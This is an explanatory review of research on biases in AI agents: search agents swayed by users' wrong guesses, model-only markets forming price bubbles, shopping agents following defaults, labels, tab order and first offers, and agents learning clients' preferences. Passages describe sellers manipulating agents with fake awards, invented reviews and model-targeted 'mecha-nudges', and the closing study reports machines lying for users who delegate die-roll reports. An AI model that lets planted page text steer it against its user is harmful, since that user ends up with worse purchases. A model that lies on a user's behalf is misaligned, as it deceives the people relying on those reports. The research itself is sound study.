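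Of the cases here, only the wrong suggestion could pass a user's mistake on to the agent. It did not measurably affect Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol put the suggested name into 68% of its searches, and the share of trials in which its search results included any evidence for the right answer fell from about 76% to 35%. Whenever it opened such evidence, it rejected the user's suggestion. Telling it to look for evidence against the leading answer raised its accuracy by 40 points. The same instruction lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence.

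### Markets made up of models

In a market, the right decision also depends on what other traders do. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment on price bubbles with 15 models in place of people. In each of 50 periods, six agents forecast the next price of an asset that paid an average dividend of 3, while cash earned 5% interest. Their forecasts set the current price:

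price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The asset is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an optimistic forecast nearly comes true. Agents earned points for accuracy and none if their forecast was off by more than 7.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. When all six agents used the same model, o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. In the original experiment, five of the six groups of people produced a bubble. Prices stayed at or very near 60 with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

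Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers turned its reasoning off, so more reasoning did not always help. Saxena and colleagues suggest that to produce bubbles, a model must be capable enough to project an accelerating trend but not capable enough to work out the true value and stick to it.

Including stable models did not always keep a market stable. When six different models traded together, about half of the 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. The researchers then put a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. In each case, the added agent began by forecasting 60, lost points and then started to follow the trend.

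| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned more than they did, and bubbles grew and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini forecast more cautiously, earned less and slowed the bubbles down. Following the trend was not a bias by the usual benchmark, because a forecast of 60 is wrong when all the other agents forecast 200. So agents that each pursue their own client's profit can make prices less stable without making errors.

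Gemini 3 Flash may have had an unfair advantage because it recognised the experiment, and its responses sometimes included the price formula, which was not in the prompt. The agents also earned points for forecasts rather than profits from trades, so the results are only indirect evidence about real trading.

### Good answers do not ensure good decisions over many steps

Textbook questions give a model the evidence and test only what it concludes. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well players gathered evidence. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the others did so half the time. Players pressed buttons between 2 and 15 times, then said which one was different. A perfect player would be right in about 68% of games. People were right in about 61%, similar to the best models.

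The researchers divided each player's shortfall into losses from poor button choices and losses from poor conclusions. In the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, it reduced losses from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose buttons less well than people did. A model could therefore do very well on the classic questions and still stop searching too early or try the wrong buttons.

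Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from older or smaller models. Developers have long since replaced the models tested by Horowitz and Plonsky and by Liu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues' models could not reason before answering. Most of the models that produced bubbles were small, and the larger o3 dates from 2025. The search experiment is the best guide to recent agents, but it is much simpler than real research, with three actions and documents of about 17 words.

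Mikaelson and colleagues also tested two of the search experiment's models on simple gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol chose almost exactly by average payoff and barely reacted to the order of the options. In the search experiment, however, order changed its answers by 45.5 points, and a user's wrong guess lowered its accuracy by 42 points. Opus 5 was less consistent on the gambles, but when it searched, order affected it less and the wrong guess did not measurably lower its accuracy. Someone who used the gamble results to choose between these two agents for researching a purchase would have picked the wrong one.

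## Shopping agents faced with nudges, rankings and prices

Online shops preselect options, rank products and label some as best sellers because this sways human customers. Each of these is a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers choices without removing any or significantly changing incentives. AI agents now visit the same pages, and many react to nudges more strongly than people do. This doesn't always make their choices worse, because a label or a default can carry useful information.

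### A game with hidden prizes

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested 14 models with a game that psychologists designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each prize. Players know what each prize is worth but must pay to see how many of a given prize a basket holds.

Prize A might be worth 19 points and prize B 11. A basket holds between zero and ten of each, and five on average, so a player who chose blindly would average 5 × 19 + 5 × 11 = 150 points. A player usually loses 2 points for each number they look at. The best strategy averages about 184 points after these deductions.

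The researchers added four kinds of nudge:

- **Default:** the game offers the basket with the most prizes in total, which the player can accept or decline.
- **Suggestion:** the game recommends a random basket and shows one high number in it for free, either at the start or after the player has made a provisional choice.
- **Highlight:** looking at the numbers for one randomly chosen prize costs 1 point instead of 3.
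- **Free information:** the game shows six numbers at the start. It picks three at random and the other three by one of several rules, including one designed to help people choose well.

People chose the default basket in 88% of games. When the game offered no default, they chose that same basket in 51%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini chose the default in 99% of games, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it in every game. GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people.

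Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the study with eight models, gave these average scores:

| Player | Score without a default | Chose the default when offered | Score with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 88% | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 99% | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 100% | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 100% | 179.5 |
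| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 94% | 177.1 |

The models that always took the default scored slightly higher than people, though the difference could be due to chance. The basket with the most prizes is usually a good one, and there is no penalty for accepting it. People also failed to tell good defaults from bad ones at the start of a game, accepting both equally often. But an agent that accepts every default would do badly if a seller used the default to get rid of a poor basket.

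Agents with similar scores also used very different strategies. Without a default, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini scored about the same for opposite reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely looked at any numbers, while GPT-4o Mini often paid to see whole rows or columns. With a default, both scored as well as GPT-4o, which could play about as well as people even when there was no default. Testing agents only in games with a default would therefore not show which of them could choose well without one.

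Suggestions provide clearer evidence of error. People took the early suggestion in 35% of games. Eight of the 14 models took it significantly more often, and in the earlier version the models' rates ranged from 62% to 99%. Some interest in the suggested basket is reasonable, because if the game shows that it holds eight of the 19-point prize, those prizes alone are worth 152 points, more than an average basket. But the free number and the extra basket can't hurt a careful player, who can always ignore them. People scored about the same with and without an early suggestion. GPT-4o scored 171 without one, the same as people, but none of the eight models in the earlier version averaged more than 159 with one.

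The timing of suggestions also mattered. People followed late suggestions in 25% of games, while many models did so in 42% to 77%. Although o3 Mini followed early suggestions more often than people did, it followed only 7% of late ones.

The results for highlights are harder to interpret. When the cheaper row was not the one with the most valuable prize, people looked there first 57% of the time, and eight of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time. Cherep and colleagues call this suboptimal, but responding to a lower cost can be sensible. If the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points, the player learns nearly as much from a number in the 13-point row as from one in the 16-point row, at a third of the cost. Gemini 1.5 Pro always started with the cheaper row in these cases, yet highlighting raised its average score from 165 to 175.

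Most models also made good use of free information. People averaged 163 points when the game picked all six numbers at random and 175 when it picked three of them to be helpful. GPT-5's score rose from 172 to 180, but GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 whichever numbers it saw.

### What extra reasoning changed and cost

Asking models to think step by step, or showing them examples of people's games, did little to reduce their sensitivity to nudges. Raising the reasoning effort of the strongest models had more effect. GPT-5 chose the default in 99% of games at its lowest setting, but less often than people did at the medium setting. It took early suggestions in 64% of games at the lowest setting and 60% at the second lowest, and higher effort brought the rate closer to people's. More effort also made GPT-5 less likely to start with a misleading highlight, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more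 likely to.

In games with a default, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at the lowest setting, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, possibly because it reasoned more about whether to accept it. Cherep and colleagues estimate that for an agent making thousands of decisions a day, the extra reasoning needed to resist nudges as well as people do could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars a month.

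For defaults, spending that money on extra reasoning would have raised scores very little, because accepting every default earned about 179.5 points and the best strategy earns about 184. Extra reasoning is more useful for suggestions, which led weaker models to choose worse baskets. A firm that runs its agents at the cheapest setting would save money on every decision at the expense of customers whose agents choose badly.

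### Two products in an online shop

The game has a known best answer but doesn't look much like shopping. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic pages from a mock online shop. Its software, ABxLab, changes a page before the agent receives it. The agent has two similar products open in separate tabs and must put the better one in the cart.

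The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products. They added one of ten short texts to one product in a pair, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that it was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and then with pairs that had equal ratings and prices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that an agent chose a product.

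| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices | Seen first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
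| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 | −12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – | – |

Most models relied mainly on ratings. When ratings were equal, they chose by price, and when prices were equal too, they chose by the nudge or the order of the tabs. The Wirecutter claim had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real saving and so not strictly a nudge. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose whichever product it saw first.

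Thirty people made the same choices without equal ratings or prices, and only the nudges had a statistically significant effect on what they chose. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more easily swayed than people. But preferring a cheaper or better-rated product is not in itself a bias, and the agents had little besides ratings, prices and descriptions to go on because they knew nothing about their user's tastes. The people could pick whichever product they liked.

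The agents' weak response to the size of a difference is more troubling, because it could lead them to give up a much better product to save a dollar. In a separate test, doubling the price had only a modest effect on whether agents chose the cheaper product, and an extra rating point rarely had much effect. Cherep and colleagues suggest that a small difference is often enough to settle the choice and a larger one adds little.

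Agents treated facts about the user in a similar all-or-nothing way. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when the prompt described a user who did not trust experts. When the prompt said the user valued expert recommendations highly, agents chose the recommended product almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. A user who mentions a mild liking for bargains might therefore get an agent that considers little except price.

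### When following a cue is an error

A high rate of following a cue does not show that an agent gives the cue too much weight. Suppose that two products cost the same and one is better by an amount worth $10 to the buyer, who can't tell which. The shop labels one of them a best seller, and the label is on the better product 60% of the time. A buyer who always follows the label gets the better product 60% of the time. One who follows it in 70% of cases gets the better product less often:

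0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

The best response to this weak cue is to follow it every time. An agent that does so will look far more sensitive to the cue than people, who follow it less consistently, but it will also choose better.

Whether an agent overrates the label depends on how much extra it will pay for the labelled product. If the label marks the better product 60% of the time, and the better product is worth $10 more, the labelled product is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2 more on average, so paying $1 extra is sensible but paying $5 extra is a mistake. A test with equal prices can't show whether an agent would stop at $2 or go on to pay $5.

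By this standard, some of the ABxLab results look less alarming. Nudges shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points when ratings and prices were equal, but by only 13 when they could differ. For o3, the shifts were 48 and 8 points. These two models used nudges mostly to break ties. Claude Sonnet 4's choices still shifted by 37 points when ratings and prices could differ, so it is more likely to have passed up a better rating or price because of a label.

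A cue's value also depends on who controls it. If sellers learn that agents always follow a label, they will put it on whatever they most want to sell. If the label is on the better of two products only 40% of the time, an agent that still follows it will do worse than one that chooses at random. In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, Dolan (2026) reports a similar point about exploitation from Manuel Cherep, who added that developers might be able to detect and remove deliberate attacks on agents, but that nudges will always exist.

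Researchers can also vary how much information a cue contains. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, tests the label "Recommended by audio experts" on coffee machines as well as headphones. Another label, "A product that people love", praises the product without giving a fact to check, and a neutral label mentions a printed serial number. An agent that reacted as strongly to the empty praise as to a sales figure would be responding to the label's tone rather than to evidence.

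### Agents that operate web pages

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with agents that browse and click through web pages. The experiment used six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than those in the prize game and ABxLab, though developers have since released stronger ones.

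Each of 3,600 agents bought groceries for a meal with the user's friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent to select its "preferred product" and gave no information about the user's tastes. In one condition, the shop had already selected one product in each category. In another, it stated that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers switched which product the nudge favoured, so if the nudge had no effect, agents would pick the favoured product half the time.

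| Nudge | Chose the favoured product, reasoning off | Chose the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest customer satisfaction" | 96% | 98% |

In about half the cases, an agent would have chosen the favoured product anyway. If the nudges never turned agents away from that product, a rate of 92% means that the default changed the choice in 84% of the remaining cases, or 72% with high reasoning.

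The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time with reasoning off but only 48% with high reasoning, as if there were no default. Claude Haiku 4.5 always kept the preselected product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the product with the highest stated satisfaction, with or without reasoning.

Halimeh and colleagues interpret this using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. On their account, reasoning weakens automatic influences such as defaults but strengthens influences that work through reflection, so it changes the source of the bias instead of removing it.

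A simpler explanation is that the satisfaction claim is better evidence about the products than the default. Customer satisfaction is a sign of quality, at least if the shop is honest, and the agents knew little else that would help them choose for this user. The shop might have preselected a product because it was popular or because it had the highest profit margin. An agent that got better at using evidence would rely more on the satisfaction claim and less on the default, which is what happened on average. The differences by size also fit this explanation, since defaults had a stronger effect on the smaller models and satisfaction claims had a stronger effect on the larger ones.

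This would not make the agents safe from a dishonest shop. They could not check the satisfaction claim, and no conflicting evidence in the experiment gave them reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore can't show whether extra reasoning would help an agent notice a false claim or make it easier to persuade with one.

### Paying to look, and taking the first offer

An agent can also choose badly because it never gets the information it needs. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied this with Tool-Lab, a simulated shop in which an agent must request each product detail separately. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, describes an experiment in which eight models chose between coffee products. The table shows how often they picked the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

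| Goal | Free inspection | $10 charge per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per unit of weight | 94% | 83% |

When agents had the vague goal and faced the charge, they often failed to ask for the package weight, which they needed to work out the unit price. They also often didn't ask for the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars, so a price of $7.99 would look like $7. This odd design partly explains why they missed the cents, but some models still didn't ask for the weight when the researchers put the whole price in one field.

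If the $10 charge were real, agents would often be right not to pay it, because few people would save that much on a packet of coffee. By expected utility, the 29% may be more sensible than the 83%, which suggests that agents treated a specific goal as an order to follow at almost any cost. The experiment also shows that software without human limits on effort can still neglect information if its instructions or designers make it expensive to look. Clients who care about unit price can avoid much of this problem by telling the agent.

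In other cases, agents stop looking even though they have been told what to look for. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay for one.

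GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost unaffected by a business's position in the search results, but they strongly favored the first offer they received. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. Bansal and colleagues describe this as satisficing, which means settling for the first option that is good enough.

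Satisficing, or accepting the first good-enough option, is sensible for a person who would have to phone ten restaurants, but it is harder to justify for an agent that can easily wait for several replies. Even if the later offers were no better, the agent could not know that before they arrived. Businesses dealing with agents that satisfice would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting prices.

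More choice also made results worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so that the first offers they received were often poor.

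The same market provides some evidence that a clear goal protects capable agents from persuasion. When businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors to their descriptions, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to manipulate. Nudges had strongly affected GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in ABxLab, but those agents had no requirements to check the products against.

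### Sensitivities that people share and those that they do not

Agents and people often react to a nudge in the same direction, which suggests that models learned some of these reactions from human text. The similarity may extend to images. In 2026, Cherep and colleagues used an image-editing model to find edits that made vision models more likely to choose an option, and found that the edited images swayed people as well. But models didn't necessarily copy every shared reaction from people. Both may favour best sellers because popularity is some evidence of quality.

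A more demanding test is whether a model's reactions change under the same conditions as people's. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests this with 140,000 product choices. In some, the agent browses a curated page with staff picks, and in others it uses a comparison page sorted by price. Research on people predicts that price will matter less in a setting associated with pleasure than in one associated with practical use. A model that had copied human habits in detail should show the same difference.

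Other reactions have no obvious human source. In the prize game, some models searched along diagonals or favoured the leftmost columns, which people did not do. In ABxLab, tab order pushed GPT-4.1 Nano towards the first product and Gemini 2.5 Pro towards the second, both times far more strongly than order usually affects people. These habits probably come from how the models process text or from their training. Cherep and colleagues also suspect that models trained to please users are too ready to treat anything on a page as an instruction.

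A client who sees a best-seller label can guess that it swayed the agent, but might not notice a phrase that affects only models. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use the term "mecha-nudges" for changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people.

Sellers may already be making such changes. Frey and Ethayarajh analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, to see how they changed after the release of ChatGPT. According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, the signs of mecha-nudging were strong for ordinary consumer goods, but not statistically significant in art and collectibles or in books and music, where buyers may object to AI use. Sellers could be adapting their listings to agents, or they could be using ChatGPT to write them, except where customers would mind, and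 models happen to respond to text written by other models.

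## People who hand an agent their preferences

Most of the shopping agents had no information about the tastes of the people they were buying for. A real person can describe what they want or let the agent work from their past choices. Economists call the descriptions stated preferences and the choices revealed preferences. Either could pass a bias on to the agent, but they might not do so to the same degree.

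### Words against past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared giving an AI agent a person's past choices with giving it written instructions. In their online experiment, 267 Americans each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they chose from 13 new, similar pairs. For each person, the researchers gave one agent the 13 earlier choices and another only the written instructions. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5. The match rate is the share of new pairs in which an agent picked the same lottery as the person.

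The computer paid each participant for one lottery, drawn either from their own new choices or from those an agent had made for them. Participants didn't know that the agent's choices would be judged against their new ones, so they had no reason to make their new choices match their written instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions, since an AI might have written it.

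| Basis for predicting the new choices | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions and past choices together | 72% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the past choices | 73% |
| Past choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility formula fitted to the past choices | 75% |

On pairs with an obvious answer, the agent with written instructions matched 95% of people's choices and the agent with past choices matched 99%. On the other pairs, both matched between 66% and 70%. The three-point gap between the two agents is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13 per person. With GPT-5.4 in place of Claude, the rates were 72% and 74%.

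Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. People's instructions matched only 70% of the choices they had made just before writing them. Claude's descriptions, based on the same choices, matched 80% and did about as well on the new pairs as the choices themselves. The descriptions were also more than six times as long as the instructions. People tended to use words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude used "expected" and "value".

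The bonus could also explain the gap, because it depended on what the agent's lottery paid, not on whether the agent matched the person. Someone who thought their own choices had been poor could sensibly have asked for better ones. Judging the instructions by the match rate would count that as a failure, because it assumes that people wanted what they chose.

### One pair of choices through the experiment

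Six of the 13 pairs in each half tested for the kind of reversal Allais found. The table shows four of these questions, which test for the common ratio effect.

| Stage | Question | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
| First half | 2 | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |
| Second half | 3 | 95% chance of $3 | 91% chance of $4 |
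| Second half | 4 | 11% chance of $3 | 10% chance of $4 |

The first two questions are Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problem with smaller prizes. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and let R be the utility of $4 divided by the utility of $3. A person who takes a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4 must have an R below 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If the same person then takes a 20% chance of $4 over a 25% chance of $3, R must also be above 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25, so no value of R fits both choices.

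Suppose this person does the same in the second half, choosing the 95% chance of $3 and then the 10% chance of $4. The first answer requires an R below 0.95 ÷ 0.91 = 1.044, and the second requires an R above 0.11 ÷ 0.10 = 1.1. An agent that copies the reversal matches both answers, but one that follows expected utility can't, because no single R meets both requirements.

| Agent | Question 3 | Question 4 | Matches |
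|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reversal | $3 | $4 | 2 |
| Expected utility, R above 1.1 | $4 | $4 | 1 |
| Expected utility, R between 1.044 and 1.1 | $4 | $3 | 0 |
| Expected utility, R below 1.044 | $3 | $3 | 1 |

An agent that tried to make sense of the first two answers would probably settle on an R near 1.25, where the person comes closest to being consistent, and choose the $4 prize both times. On question 3, that choice is worth $3.64 on average, compared with $2.85 for the person's own choice. It would count as a miss in the match rate, although the person gains an average of 79 cents by the expected-utility benchmark.

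Ellis and Huang deliberately removed the certain option from the second half. Someone who reversed in the first half only because they like certainty might therefore choose consistently in the second, and an agent that copied the reversal would then choose wrongly for them.

### Whether the agent smooths the bias away

Three-quarters of participants showed at least one of four possible Allais-type reversals. Each additional reversal was associated with a match rate 3.8 percentage points lower for the agent with written instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with past choices, though the difference between the two drops was only marginally significant. The agent with written instructions had a match rate of 77% for people with no reversals and 61% for people with all four. The rates for the agent with past choices were 78% and 67%.

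The agent with past choices also agreed with the fitted expected-utility formula on 80% of the new pairs. The formula describes each person with one number for risk aversion and another for consistency of choice, so it can represent an Allais reversal only as an error. An agent that closely follows the formula may likewise learn how cautious a person is without reproducing their inconsistency.

The published averages allow a rough check. The agent matched the person 74% of the time, the formula did so 75% of the time, and the two disagreed with each other 20% of the time. Since every question had only two answers, the share of questions on which both matched the person is:

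(0.74 + 0.75 − 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.645

On 9.5% of questions (74 − 64.5), the agent therefore matched the person's choice and the formula did not. The formula was wrong on 25% of questions, so when people departed from it, the agent chose as they did about 38% of the time and followed the formula about 62% of the time. For the agent with written instructions, which agreed with the formula on 73% of questions, the same calculation gives 46% and 54%.

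This suggests that an agent working from past choices removes part of the bias of the person it chooses for. But this inference rests on averages, and it is tentative because not every departure from the formula is a bias. A person who answered two of these questions at random would show a reversal, in one direction or the other, half the time. Even an agent that copied biases perfectly would find that person's choices hard to predict.

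Smoothing can also preserve part of a bias. If a person takes the certain $3 because they give certainty too much weight, the formula may represent that as a general dislike of risk. The agent would then be consistent, but more cautious in every choice than the person would want on reflection.

With GPT-5.4, each reversal lowered the match rate of the choice-data agent by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.7 points for the agent with written instructions. GPT-5.4 may therefore have copied more of the pattern than Claude did. To find out, researchers would have to count the reversals in each agent's own answers and compare that with the count for the person it acts for. The paper's main results don't include such a count.

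### Choosing which information to hand over

Participants also had to decide which of the two agents should act for them, and 61% chose the one given their past choices. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. About 36% picked the agent with the lower match rate, as did nearly half of those who chose the agent given their written instructions. Some of this is bad luck, because with 13 questions and such a small average gap, the method that is worse on average will often do better by chance. People also overestimated the gap, and those who chose to rely on their written instructions had on average written worse ones than those who didn't.

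When participants explained their decision, 76% mentioned what the AI could do and 49% mentioned how well they could explain themselves. This may be part of the problem, since the difference between the two agents was the quality of the explanation.

Giving Claude both the instructions and the past choices did not help either. The agent with only the instructions and the agent with only the past choices disagreed on 26% of the new pairs. In these cases, Claude, given both, followed the instructions 66% of the time, although they were the less accurate guide. GPT-5.4 did so 40% of the time. When GPT-5.4 ran all the agents, the one with both kinds of information did about as well as the one with only past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals, but they did not test this, and the two models differ in many other ways.

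Whether an agent follows a client's instructions or their past choices could matter a good deal if the client has a bias. Suppose someone who has held on to losing shares for years writes, "Ignore what I paid." These results suggest that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 would be more likely to follow that instruction than the client's record. If the client instead gave the agent a rule against selling at a loss, but had often broken that rule, the same tendency would pass on the bias in the rule.

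### Expecting the agent to choose as you would

People who think an agent already shares their tastes have little reason to describe them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested this belief in January 2025 by asking 300 Americans to make nine choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then to predict the average choice of an AI told to act for a human user. Participants read the AI's exact instructions, which contained no information about the user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of the right answer. The AI was GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first.

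The amounts in the table are in tokens worth a tenth of a cent.

| Problem | People's choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake from 100 on a 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Stake from 200 on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |

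On average, people expected the AI to choose much as people do. But it was more cautious than they were on the first gamble, bolder on the second, and far more patient. Both gambles had a positive average return, so anyone who cared only about average winnings would have staked everything.

He and colleagues measure this error with a number, r, which is 0 when the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 when it equals the AI's. Across the nine problems, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. For the first gamble it was 0.15, which makes the participants' predictions look more accurate than they were, because r ignores the direction of an error. They thought the AI would stake more than people do, but it staked less.

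Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. For the two gambles, someone who staked ten tokens more than another participant predicted that the AI would stake about four more. He and colleagues call this self-projection and measure its strength with ρ (rho), which was about 0.4 here. GPT-4o knew nothing about the participants, so its choices could not vary with theirs. A little projection is reasonable for anyone unsure how the AI behaves, because a person's own taste is some evidence of what people in general like. But participants with more experience of AI tools projected about as much as the others. In a later experiment, another 300 people projected to a similar degree when predicting other people's choices.

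The researchers modeled how these mistakes would affect delegation. The right action for a person is ω + θ, where ω (omega) depends on the situation and θ (theta) is the distance between the person's taste and the average taste. The AI takes the action ω + b, where b is its bias relative to the average person. The person believes the AI will take the action ω + r × b + ρ × θ. The loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right one.

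The person doesn't know ω at the start. They can act on their taste alone, pay a cost c to look into the situation, or delegate for free. If the AI's bias averages out to zero across situations, they delegate when:

r² × E[b²] + (1 − ρ)² × θ² < min{V, c + V × S ÷ (V + S)}

The left side is the loss the person expects from delegating. Its first part is the AI's average squared bias, E[b²], shrunk by r², and its second part is the loss from having unusual tastes, shrunk by (1 − ρ)². The right side is the loss from the better of the two alternatives. V is the variance of ω, which is also the expected loss from acting without looking. S is the variance of the error in what the person learns by looking.

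Suppose V is 4, looking reveals ω exactly but adds a loss of 2, the AI's average squared bias is 1, and θ is 1.5. The true expected loss from delegating is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so this person should look and decide for themselves. But with an r of 0.15 and a ρ of 0.4, they expect to lose only 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 by delegating, so they delegate and end up 1.25 worse off on average than if they had looked.

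Under such beliefs, a better AI can also do more harm. Suppose a person has average tastes and an r of 0.5, V is still 4, and the AI's bias is always 4.1. The person expects to lose (0.5 × 4.1)² = 4.2 by delegating, so they would rather act without looking, which loses them 4. If developers reduce the bias to 3.9, the expected loss from delegating falls to 3.8, and the person delegates whenever they would lose more than that by looking. Their true loss is then 3.9² = 15.2, although they would have lost only 4 by acting without looking.

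This part of the work is only theory, because participants made predictions and never delegated anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people would hand over a decision they should have kept. Developers have also long since replaced GPT-4o, and the values of r may differ for current models. Self-projection could last longer, because it depends on people rather than any particular model, but it would become less of a mistake if agents learned their users' tastes.

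The belief may also affect which biases clients pass on to an agent. A client who thinks any sensible investor would keep the $80 share until it recovers may never tell the agent to do so. The agent would then sell or hold according to the model's own tendencies, which could surprise the client.

### Setting a goal instead of a rule

The way people give instructions can change what they ask for, as well as how accurately the agent understands it. The clearest evidence concerns cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who could profit from having a machine lie for them.

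In the first experiment, 597 people each had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and the results were almost the same as in the first.

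| How people gave the reports or instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

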